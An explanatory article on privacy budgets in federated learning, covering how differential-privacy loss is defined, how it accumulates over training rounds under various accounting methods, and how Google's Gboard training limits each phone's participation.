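# Privacy budgets in federated learning: how the loss adds up over training rounds, and what users should be told

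## Federated training and what a privacy budget measures

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate devices or organisations. In its original form, the raw data stay where they are and participants send only model updates over the network. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and joint models that hospitals train on medical records and banks train on payment data.

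Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can change when someone adds or removes one contributor's data. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) describes it as a promise from the data holder to the person the data is about that letting a study use their data will not affect them, for better or worse, whatever other information is available. The strength of this promise depends on the privacy loss, which is how strongly an output indicates that a system did or did not use one contributor's data. A privacy budget is the most privacy loss the system permits. A stated budget means little unless the reader knows which data it covers and over what period.

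### One round of training

The model behind a phone keyboard's suggestions is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions improve. Federated training does this in rounds. *DP-LAC* (2026) gives a compact description of one:

1. The server sends the current model, W, to a randomly chosen group of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data. On a keyboard, this means shifting the parameters so that the word the user really typed next becomes a likelier suggestion.
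3. Each device subtracts the model it received from the model it now has and sends back the difference, its update.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging, and changes W accordingly. The next round starts from the new model.

A device can take one training step or many before it reports. Phones usually take many, because the network is slow and training needs a great number of steps.

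*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes how Google trained a next-word model for Spanish-language users of Gboard, its Android keyboard. The model had about 1.3 million parameters. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices in each round, for a total of 13 million contributions.

### Why keeping data on the device is not enough

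An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a device's training data from its update. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows how to do this for a network whose first layer consists of simple on-off units. Each unit multiplies the input by a set of weights, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If only one image x in a device's batch switches a given unit on, the update contains c·x for that unit's weights and c for its constant, where c is a single number. Dividing the first by the second gives the exact image. The attacker then subtracts that image's share from the rest of the update, which often leaves another unit with only one image contributing to it, and repeats the process. A server that only observed an honest training run recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128.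 The attack requires a first layer of this type and devices that report after one step, so it does not transfer directly to a keyboard model whose updates sum up many steps.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This hides the individual updates, which are the easiest target, but the sum can still leak training data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) presents an attack in which a participant who follows the rules reconstructs other people's text from the combined update alone.

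Data can also leak through the finished model, which far more people can access. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five institutions that jointly adapted language models to Chinese legal documents over ten rounds. One institution then took phrases that came just before names, addresses and birthdays in its own files, fed them to the shared model and collected the completions. At best, it recovered 56.6% of the personal details that appeared in a chosen victim institution's files but not in its own, though it could not tell which institution each detail came from.

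Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, report much lower figures. They prompted a shared model with the openings of one participant's texts and counted how often it produced something close to another participant's text. This happened for 0.05% of prompts in summarisation, 1.4% in dialogue and none in classification, where the outputs were too short to register. These results are compatible with the 56.6%, which is the share of secrets that at least one prompt recovered, whereas Udsa and colleagues measured the share of prompts that recovered anything. They also trained the same model centrally and found no clear evidence that the federated version memorised less. Both experiments involve a handful of institutions and language models with billions of parameters, so neither gives a leakage rate for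 a small keyboard model that learns from millions of phones. They do show that a model can reveal training data that never left the participant who held it. McMahan and Thakurta, writing about Google's own system, also acknowledge that federated learning alone does not directly address memorisation.

### The definition of differential privacy

A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

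P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ only in whether they include one particular contributor's data. M can be a single round or an entire training run, with the model as its output. The inequality must hold in both directions, so neither dataset can make any result much more likely than the other does. M must be random because a deterministic procedure would generally produce one model with Alice's data and a different one without it, and anyone able to compute both could tell whether her data was used.

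Epsilon (ε) sets the size of the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the two datasets give identical probabilities, so the output carries no information about anyone. The factor by which the probabilities can differ grows exponentially with ε. It is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5.

In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines illustrates the definition with an old survey technique. In his example, respondents are asked whether they have used illegal drugs in the past week, and each secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth; on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second coin. A drug user answers yes with probability 75%, and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A yes doesn't prove that the respondent used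 drugs, but researchers can still estimate the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of the yeses and 250 of the noes came from the second coin. That leaves about 150 yeses among 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

Delta (δ) is a very small allowance, often one in millions, for outcomes in which the epsilon (ε) limit may fail. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that a procedure can satisfy the definition while its privacy loss exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. Many people therefore misread δ when they treat it as the probability that the ε guarantee fails.

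### Clipping and noise

To meet the definition, a federated system must first limit how much any one device can change the result. It does this by clipping each update, which is a vector with one entry per parameter, to a maximum length C. The system scales any longer update down to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. With C = 1, for example, an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. After clipping, adding or removing one device changes the sum of the updates by at most C.

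The system then adds a random number to every parameter of the sum, drawn from a bell curve whose spread is C times a chosen factor, the noise multiplier. Without this noise, someone who knew all the other updates could subtract them from the sum to find the last one. The updates have to be clipped first because a phone could otherwise send one too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. The noise does not have to grow with the number of devices. When the server averages over 6,500 devices, it divides the noise by 6,500 as well, which is why strong protection is easier to achieve in large deployments than in small ones.

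The cap applies to the whole update, however the device computed it. Extra training steps on the phone therefore add no privacy loss, as *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (2022) notes, and only communication rounds count toward it.

### What an observer can learn

Epsilon also has a reading in terms of bets. Imagine an observer who knows everybody's data in full and is unsure of one thing only, whether the system used the data of a certain person. The observer starts with a probability p that it did, and then sees the output. With δ left aside, the output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε, so the new probability is at most

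p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)).

For an observer who starts at 50%, the upper limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the upper limit is about 73% and the lower limit is about 27%.

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% |

These are upper bounds on what an extremely well-informed attacker could learn, and a real attacker will usually learn less. At ε = 5 the bound is so high that the guarantee alone rules out very little, though the system may protect users better in practice.

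Including δ weakens the guarantee slightly. Kazan and colleagues consider a staff survey with ε = 0.1 and δ of one in ten million, and a manager who thinks it 50% likely that a certain employee gave a critical answer. They prove that the manager's belief stays between 48% and 52% with at least 99% probability, whereas it would be certain to stay in that range if δ were zero.

A privacy budget measures only the effect of one person's participation. A study that finds smoking causes lung cancer will change everyone's estimate of a known smoker's health, whether or not that smoker took part. Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of inference and is not meant to prevent it.

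### The unit of privacy

"One contributor" in the definition can mean one example or one user, and the choice matters as much as epsilon does. If the unit is a single example, such as one typed sentence, the guarantee hides whether that sentence was in the data. It protects a user who typed the same address in two hundred sentences much less. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) traces the difference to where the system clips. The standard method for central training clips each example's contribution, while its federated counterpart clips the whole update that a user's data produces.

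In federated systems on phones, the second kind of guarantee is generally called user-level, but the server can only tell devices apart. McMahan and Thakurta say that their analysis treats the data on each device as a different user, so a person with a phone and a tablet counts as two users. Kazan and colleagues report that other systems often protect one user's data for one day at a time. An ε of 1 gives a different guarantee depending on whether it applies per sentence, per device or per person, and only the last matches what most people would take "your data" to mean.

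### Where the noise enters, and whom the user has to trust

With central noise, the server receives the updates, clips them if the devices have not, and adds noise to the sum. This gives the best accuracy for a given ε. The guarantee protects users from people who see the model afterwards, but not from the operator. Users have to trust the operator to add the noise it claims to add and not to exploit the updates it sees.

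With local noise, each device randomises its own update before sending it, much as the survey respondents did, so the user needs to trust only the software on the device. However, the result is less accurate. If 6,500 devices each add as much noise as a central server would add once, the random errors partly cancel, but the sum still has about 81 times as much noise (the square root of 6,500).

Distributed noise is a compromise in which each device adds a small share of noise, too little to protect it alone. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the total, in which the shares add up to the amount of noise a central server would add. As Desfontaines notes in *A glossary of differential privacy terms*, no central party learns everyone's data. The user relies instead on the cryptography and on enough of the other devices adding their shares.

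Where to add noise and what unit of data to protect are separate choices. A central server can add noise to protect either single examples or all of a user's data, although the documentation of Flower, a software framework for federated learning, treats central noise and user-level privacy as the same thing.

Google's newest system again changes what users have to trust. Daly and colleagues describe how Gboard phones now encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments, isolated hardware that lets outsiders verify which program it runs. The hardware releases decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log, and those programs compute the updates, clip them and add the noise. Outsiders can now read the server's program. Under the earlier system, a determined owner could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what the server did.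 But the training data now leaves the phone, and the user depends on the chips' security, which has known weaknesses. Owners can opt out under either system. Whether this is still federated learning depends on the definition. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) had already proposed one based on privacy principles, such as people's control over which computations may use their data, and it does not specify where the computing happens.

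### From one round to many

Under all of these arrangements, a person's privacy loss adds up when the system uses their data repeatedly. In the Spanish Gboard run, a phone could contribute once every 24 hours for six days. Suppose each contribution carried a guarantee of ε = 1. The simplest rule for combining rounds adds the epsilons, and at a total of 6 the observer who started at 50% could end above 99%. Better rules give lower totals, but the total still rises with each contribution. Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Weights and Gradients* that a guarantee for one round is insufficient and that a system has to track the cumulative loss, partly because an attacker can compare successive versions of the model.

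It is less clear how to tell people about the total privacy loss than how to track it, and there is no settled rule on what a phone's owner must be told. When NIST, the US standards institute, published its guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, it observed that a lack of standards hampers the technique's use, and gave the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified. The guidelines help organisations judge such claims.

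## How privacy loss adds up over the rounds of one training run

Releases that look harmless one at a time can expose a person when someone compares them. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's healthcare and sees a regularly updated count of employees in cancer treatment. The count includes no names, but if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is in treatment. Anyone who collects the models from successive training rounds can compare them in the same way.

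Composition is the set of rules for combining the privacy losses of several computations on the same data. The rules give quite different totals, so this section applies each of them to the same example, a training run of 1,000 rounds in which every round is 0.1-differentially private and every device takes part in every round.

### Basic composition

Let D be a dataset that includes Alice's data and D′ the same dataset without it. Suppose round j satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε_j and δ = 0.

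1. Whatever model round j produces, that model is at most e^(ε_j) times as likely under D as under D′.
2. The probability of a whole sequence of models is the product of the probabilities of the single rounds.
3. The ratio between the two datasets for the whole sequence is therefore at most e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) · … · e^(ε_T) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T).

The same argument works in the other direction, so the epsilons add. In the example, the total is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Since e^100 is a 44-digit number, a guarantee at that level is worthless.

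Training rounds are not independent, because each starts from the model that the previous one produced. Their privacy losses can still be added up as long as every round meets its own limit whatever the earlier models were. In *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage*, Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for devices that add their own noise. It holds even if the server sends manipulated models, provided that the server learns about the device's data only through the noisy updates.

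With δ = 0, no general rule is better than basic composition. Steinke shows this with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The total loss reaches the maximum given by basic composition only if the noise in every round pushes the result in the same direction as Alice's data. Over 1,000 rounds, the probability of that is 2^(−1000), or about one in 10^301, so this worst case won't happen in practice.

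### Advanced composition

The privacy loss of one round is the logarithm of the ratio in step 1 for the model that the round produced. A positive value is evidence that the system used Alice's data, and a negative value is evidence that it didn't. The loss of the whole run is the sum over its rounds.

In the example, each round's loss is between −0.1 and 0.1, and many of the losses cancel. They don't cancel completely, because evidence points towards the truth on average, but the average loss per round is at most ε²/2, or 0.005. Over 1,000 rounds, the total averages at most 5, with a standard deviation of at most about 3.2. A total of 100 would be about 30 standard deviations above the average.

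Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. If the guarantee allows a small δ, then T rounds with the same ε have a total of

ε_total = ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The first term covers the random spread of the loss and the second covers its average. For the example with δ = 10^(−6), they come to 16.6 and 10.5, for a total of about 27.1. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) calculates a total of 24.09 for the same 1,000 rounds in its own federated system, which is lower only because it allows a δ of 10^(−4). If the individual rounds have their own δ values, the sum of those values is added to the δ used here.

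The theorem helps only when there are many rounds. In the example, plain addition gives the lower total for the first 34 rounds. For six contributions at ε = 1 each, as in the earlier Gboard illustration, the formula gives about 23 and addition gives 6. Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the smaller.

### Rényi accounting and zCDP

Advanced composition uses only the ε and δ of each round, so it loses information about the kind of noise that produced them. This matters particularly for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which most systems add. Gaussian noise can cause an arbitrarily large privacy loss, so no finite ε holds with δ = 0, but large losses are extremely rare.

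Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced a procedure that makes use of this, the moments accountant. Researchers later recognised its central quantity as one from information theory, the Rényi divergence, and now usually speak of Rényi accounting. With Z as the privacy loss of one round and E[·] as the average over the noise, the cost of the round at an order α greater than 1 is

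R(α) = ln E[e^((α−1)Z)] / (α − 1),

for whichever pair of neighbouring datasets makes it largest. A high order gives rare, large losses more weight. The accountant computes the cost at many orders and adds up each order's costs over the rounds. This works because the exponential turns a sum of losses into a product, whose average the accountant can bound one round at a time. At the end it converts the result to an ordinary epsilon,

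ε = R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

at whichever order gives the lowest value.

Suppose one contributor can change the sum of the updates by at most 1 (the sensitivity), and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the sum. The Rényi privacy loss at order α is then α/(2σ²) for one round and αT/(2σ²) after T rounds. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for federated training. If updates are clipped to length C, the same formula holds with σ as the noise multiplier, which is the noise's standard deviation divided by C, because the loss depends only on that ratio.

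Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, covers the case where the cost is at most ρα at every order. A single number, ρ (rho), then describes the whole curve, and the rhos of successive rounds add. Gaussian noise with sensitivity 1 therefore gives

ρ = T/(2σ²).

Putting ρα into the conversion formula and choosing the best order, α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

A round that is ε-differentially private has a ρ of at most ε²/2, whatever kind of noise it uses. In the example, ρ is at most 0.005 per round and 5 for the run, so the total ε is at most 5 + 16.6, or about 21.6. The 2010 theorem gives 27.1 because it has the same spread term, 16.6, but a looser bound on the average loss, 10.5 instead of 5. Gaussian noise with a multiplier of 10 also has ρ = 5 after 1,000 rounds, so its total is the same.

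| Rounds at ε = 0.1 each | Basic composition | Advanced composition (2010) | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 157.7 | 102.6 |

While the total is small, privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is how people often summarise these results. Later, the average loss dominates, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Between 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, the zCDP total rises almost fivefold, whereas square-root growth would raise it about 3.2-fold.

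### Numerical accounting

The formulas so far are all upper bounds that someone can write on one line. A computer can do better by working with the privacy loss distribution itself, meaning the full list of possible losses and their probabilities. For a run of several rounds, the accountant combines the distributions of the single rounds by convolution, the standard operation for finding the distribution of a sum. It then reads off the δ that belongs to any given ε from

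δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))],

where Z is now the loss of the whole run. Current software speeds this up with Fourier transforms after rounding the losses to a grid. A finer grid gives a tighter result and takes longer.

For the Gaussian version of the example, the calculation is exact even without a grid, because a sum of bell curves is also a bell curve. The result is about 19.4, compared with 21.6 from the zCDP formula. If all we know about each round is that it is 0.1-differentially private, the best possible total is also a little above 19. Better mathematics therefore couldn't lower the total much further for this run.

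An outcome whose privacy loss is slightly above ε adds only a fraction of its probability to δ. In the Gaussian example, the loss therefore exceeds 19.4 with a probability of about 2.6 in a million, although δ is one in a million.

### Same noise, different totals

Abadi and colleagues compared the moments accountant with advanced composition for one configuration. Each training step used a random 1% of the examples, the noise multiplier was 4 and δ was 10^(−5). After 100 passes through the data, which is 10,000 steps, advanced composition gave ε = 9.34 and the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26. After 400 passes, they gave 24.22 and 2.55, respectively.

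Both calculations covered the same training with the same noise, so the choice of method did not change how much the models revealed. A better accountant gives a tighter upper bound on the same privacy loss. A company that replaces its accounting software can therefore announce a lower epsilon for an existing model without making anyone's data safer.

More precise accounting can leave users with less protection, because developers often fix the total first and then choose the noise to fit. Suppose an operator wants a total ε of 21.6 over 1,000 rounds. By simple addition, each round could have an ε of only 0.0216. With zCDP, each round can have an ε of 0.1, which needs less than a quarter as much Laplace noise. The model becomes more accurate and the stated total remains true, but users lose the extra protection that simple addition gave them.

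Better accounting cannot compensate for too little noise. At ε = 21.6, an outcome can be 2.4 billion times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. Reducing ε to 1 in the example, with every device in every round, requires a noise multiplier of about 169 under the zCDP formula. Systems generally reach low totals by using each person's data in only some of the rounds.

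### Amplification by random sampling

If each round uses a random part of the data, anyone's data has a good chance of not being in it, and an observer can't tell whether it was. Both facts reduce the privacy loss. Suppose a computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and each person's data enters it with probability p. Measured over the whole population, the computation then satisfies differential privacy with

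ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ.

For small ε, this is close to p times ε. If each round of the example uses a random 1% of devices, the epsilon per round drops from 0.1 to about 0.00105, and the zCDP total for 1,000 rounds drops from 21.6 to about 0.18. A device still contributes to ten rounds on average, and if the observer could identify those ten rounds, its total epsilon would be 1.

The benefit of sampling is smaller when a single round reveals a lot. At ε = 5 and p = 1%, the formula gives 0.91, far more than 0.05, which is one hundredth of ε. For Gaussian noise, accountants get tighter totals by analysing the sampling and noise together over all rounds, as the moments accountant did. The total then grows roughly in proportion to p√T/σ, as long as the noise is not too small.

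These savings depend on conditions that a federated system can easily fail to meet:

- The observer must not know who was in the sample. A server that picks the devices for each round does know, so the saving does not protect users from that server. It can still protect them from people who see only the models.
- One person's selection must not give away the selection of others. Steinke's counterexample is a scheme that uses everyone with probability p and otherwise nobody. Each person is in with probability p, but the scheme gives no meaningful amplification.
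- The calculation must match the way the system samples. The usual formulas assume Poisson sampling, in which each person or record enters independently, so the size of the sample varies. If the sample has a fixed size, leaving one person out means taking another in, and the analysis has to compare datasets in which one contributor replaces another.

The last condition causes practical problems. Behnia and colleagues point out that the standard Rényi and numerical accountants assume Poisson sampling, which varies the batch size and makes memory use unpredictable. In their test with 30,000 images per participant, memory use reached 46 GB, compared with a steady 14 GB for fixed batches. Their accountant for fixed batches requires roughly twice as much noise for the same epsilon, which lowers accuracy by about one percentage point on most of their tasks.

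Random selection is difficult with phones because an operator can select only among the devices that are available. Del Pozzo and colleagues warn that slow devices can systematically drop out of training while fast ones take part too often, which exposes the fast ones to greater privacy risk. Their protocol tries to even out participation by favouring devices that have been silent in recent rounds. However, this makes a device's selection depend on its history, so the simple formula for independent sampling no longer applies. Operators who can't guarantee random selection can instead limit how often each device takes part and correlate the noise between rounds.

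### Why hidden intermediate models do not help here

All the rules so far bound what an observer could learn from the results of every round. Someone who sees only the final model has less to go on, and in some cases researchers can prove that this matters a great deal. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied ordinary training with noise in every step, in which only the last model becomes public. They found that the privacy loss grows at first and then stops growing, however long the training continues. Up to a constant factor, the Rényi cost is

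(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, Dn/(Lη)},

where n is the number of examples, L the most that one example can contribute to the direction of a step, η the step size and D the width of the region in which the model's parameters must stay.

To see why, suppose two training runs use the same noise, but only one includes Alice's data. Each step that uses her data pulls the runs slightly apart. They can never be more than D apart, because both must stay inside the region, and the noise in later steps blurs the difference between them. So only about the last Dn/(Lη) steps count toward the privacy loss, which is roughly the number of steps the runs would need to drift D apart.

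The result does not cover a neural keyboard model, because it assumes that the loss function is smooth and convex, roughly a landscape with a single valley. Under that assumption, a training step never moves two models further apart. Altschuler and Talwar note that the assumption is too restrictive for deep networks and that it is unclear whether it can be removed.

Even for a convex model, the usual federated arrangement violates the theorem's other assumption, that the intermediate models stay hidden. The server sends the current model to the devices selected in each round, so the server and thousands of participants see intermediate models, and a participant can save those from several rounds. A guarantee against such participants has to cover the whole sequence of models, and the total privacy loss keeps rising with the number of rounds. Training inside trusted hardware, as in Google's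 newest system, could in principle keep the intermediate models secret, but the theorem would still require a convex model.

### Totals in recent experiments

Tertulino and Alencar (2026), in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, trained a small neural network to predict heart disease risk across five simulated hospitals. They ran 100 rounds on 30,000 synthetic patient records, with a noise multiplier of 1.0 and δ = 10^(−5), and reported a total ε of about 13.4.

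When models are trained on phones, privacy loss adds up per round, but in this study it adds up per training step, because each hospital clips the contribution of every record and adds noise at every step. With about 6,000 records per hospital, batches of 32 and five passes per round, there are about 937 steps per round and 93,750 in the run. If every step used every record, ρ would be 93,750/2 and the zCDP formula would give an epsilon above 48,000. Almost all of the difference between that and 13.4 comes from sampling, because each step uses only about 0.5% of a hospital's records. The 13.4 figure holds only if the sampling is random. Tertulino and Alencar describe splitting the records into batches, which would not meet this condition unless the software redraws the batches independently at each step.

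The accountant computes 13.4 as if an observer could see all 937 steps, even though the hospital sends out a model only once per round. The true loss may therefore be lower, but no theorem like Altschuler and Talwar's is available to show this for a neural network.

With an ε of 13.4, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 660,000, apart from δ. An observer who starts at 50% could end up practically certain that the training used the record. Tertulino and Alencar describe totals between 10 and 15 as a balanced choice that prevents reconstruction attacks. The model may well resist such attacks, but the bound is not evidence that it does. They also cite ε of about 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the US census as comparable, without giving the unit of privacy for either.

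The paper's privacy guarantee covers a single patient record, because the clipping applies per record, although the paper also describes the protection as "client level". The same guarantee does not extend to a whole hospital or to a patient with several records. For two records, the standard conversion doubles ε to 26.8 and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, which here makes δ larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Recalculating from the Rényi costs might give a usable figure for two records, but the published total does not provide one.

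The server in this study also smooths the updates over time, which averages out some of the noise. This recovers accuracy without adding to the privacy loss, because a result computed only from the noisy updates can't reveal more than the updates themselves. The model's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.78 with noise and 0.84 without it.

*Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller, 2026) shows how quickly the total privacy loss rises when the noise is low. Three participants trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, until its accuracy stopped improving. Wang and colleagues set δ to one divided by the size of the dataset and used a Rényi accountant. They took the highest total among the three participants and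 averaged it over ten runs.

| Noise multiplier | Total ε at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.25 | 1,090 |
| 0.1 | 14,700 |
| 0.05 | 117,000 |
| Below 0.05 | Above 10^8 |

They also attacked the system with four methods for reconstructing training images from updates. A noise multiplier of 0.1 was enough to reduce the success rate of all four to below 0.5%. For the two methods in which a dishonest server alters the model to extract data, 0.005 was enough, with a total privacy loss above 10^8.

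These findings are consistent. The total privacy loss bounds what any attack could achieve, but at 10^8 the bound is too loose to offer any protection. The experiments show that four particular attacks failed on one small network. They don't show whether a better reconstruction attack would succeed, or whether an attacker could find out that a certain image was in the training data, which is easier than reconstructing it. I would not call such a system differentially private in any useful sense, even though it adds noise and an accountant can compute an epsilon for it. The unit of privacy is again a single image, although Wang and colleagues write of protecting "client-level data".

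Comparing totals across studies is harder still. Wei and colleagues list more than 70 papers on differentially private federated learning. Some protect single samples and others protect whole participants. The papers use at least five accounting methods, and their values of δ range from 10^(−9) to 10^(−2) and higher. In the 1,000-round example with ρ = 5, changing only δ from 10^(−2) to 10^(−9) raises the ε given by the zCDP formula from 14.6 to 25.4.

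A single total can also be wrong for individual participants. Behnia and colleagues observe that conventional accountants do not track each participant separately, so they may under- or overestimate the loss of those who join only now and then. Their method counts the updates that each participant has sent. In the 1,000-round example, a device whose data enters at most 100 rounds has a total of 5.8 instead of 21.6.

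## How often one device's data is used

A round that does not use a phone's data adds nothing to that phone's privacy loss, as long as the noise in each round is independent. The round may start from a model that reflects the phone's earlier contributions, but the total already includes the privacy loss from those contributions. If k rounds use the phone's data and the noise multiplier is σ, the phone's total privacy loss is ρ = k/(2σ²), however many rounds the training takes.

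With σ = 7, a phone that contributed to all 2,000 rounds of the Spanish Gboard run would have a ρ (the zCDP measure of privacy loss) of 20.4, and a phone that contributed to six would have 0.06. Google's published figure for that run is 0.81. It is below 20.4 because Google limited how often each phone took part, and above 0.06 because Google added a different kind of noise, which loses more privacy each time a phone's data is used but damages the model much less.

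### Why phones break random sampling

The reduction in privacy loss from random sampling depends on knowing the probability that a round uses a given device. With phones, nobody knows this probability. A phone contacts the server only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so the number of available phones rises and falls over the day. The server picks from the phones that have made contact, so it is more likely to pick a phone that charges when few others do.

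McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 devices when only 1,000 are available. The server can use all of them and lose the benefit of random selection, or pause training until more become available.

Some researchers have proposed *random check-ins*, in which each phone chooses at random when to take part. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues object in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) that phones may then have to keep track of how many rounds the server has completed. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) proposes a simpler rule, under which every available phone decides at random in each round whether to join. The phone can then calculate its own privacy loss without knowing how many others took part. But a round still needs thousands of phones, so when few are available, each has to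 join with a high probability, and most of the reduction in privacy loss disappears.

Google had been clipping updates and adding noise when training Gboard models since 2020. It could not state a meaningful formal privacy guarantee because it could not reliably sample devices at random, but it could test whether the models had memorised certain phrases.

### Noise that cancels out over the run

Kairouz and colleagues developed DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), a training method that needs no random selection. Its privacy guarantee holds for any order of the data, even one that an adversary chooses.

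In the simplest kind of training, the model after any round is the starting model plus a step size times the sum of all updates so far. Its accuracy therefore depends mainly on the noise in that sum. If each round's noise is independent, the noise in the sum after 2,000 rounds is about 45 times (the square root of 2,000) as large as the noise in a single round.

DP-FTRL originally avoided this with tree aggregation. The server computes subtotals of the updates over blocks of rounds that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and adds noise once to each subtotal. To get the sum of the first seven rounds, it adds the subtotals for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the result contains three portions of noise instead of seven. The sum of the first 2,000 rounds needs only six subtotals. This means that the noise the server adds in one round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds.

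The drawback is that each update now enters up to 11 subtotals, all of which can reveal something about it. If a phone contributes twice within a block, its effect on that block's subtotal doubles and the resulting ρ quadruples, because ρ grows with the square of the effect.

The published ρ for the Spanish run follows from this. The run could use each phone up to six times, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that uses of the same phone were at least 313 rounds apart. For example, the run could use a phone in rounds 1, 314, 627, 940, 1,253 and 1,566.

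| Length of block | Uses of the phone's data in each completed block | Sum of squared effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 rounds (nine lengths) | Never more than one | 9 × 6 = 54 |
| 512 rounds | 2, 2 and 1 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |
| 1,024 rounds | 4 | 16 |

The sum is 79, so a noise multiplier of 7 gives ρ = 79/(2 × 7²) = 0.81. With independent noise, the server could reach the same ρ by adding less noise per round, but after 2,000 rounds the running sum would contain about five times as much noise.

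This calculation is easy to get wrong. In the first published version of DP-FTRL, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that one user can contribute to the same subtotal more than once when training passes over the data several times. They corrected this in December 2021, two months before Google announced the Spanish model. Overlooking the repeated uses within blocks would have made ρ about a fifth too low for the Spanish run.

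### Limiting the number of uses and the gap between them

The participation limit, maxP, is the most rounds in which a run can use one device's data. The minimum gap, minSep, is the smallest number of rounds from one use to the next. Only maxP would matter if the noise were independent, but with correlated noise minSep matters too, because uses that are close together affect the same subtotals.

Google's earlier system used a timer on each phone to stop it from rejoining until a certain period had passed, and did not set either number directly. Google could work out how many rounds had fitted into that period only after training, using the times of the rounds. The number of phones also limits the gap. With 6,500 phones per round and a population of one million, the server runs out of phones that have not yet taken part after about 153 rounds.

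Xu and colleagues lengthened the timer for the Spanish model from 24 to 144 hours. The minimum gap rose from 313 to 526 rounds, maxP fell from 6 to 3, and ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35 with the same noise multiplier. The new model was also slightly more accurate, but it had the advantage of starting from a model Google had trained on public web pages.

The following next-word models all used tree aggregation, a noise multiplier of 7 and 6,500 phones per round:

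| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | maxP | minSep | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Spain), 2022 | 4.2 million | 2,000 | 6 | 313 | 0.81 |
| Spanish (Spain), 2023 | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 |
| German, 2023 | 3.2 million | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese (Brazil), 2023 | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |

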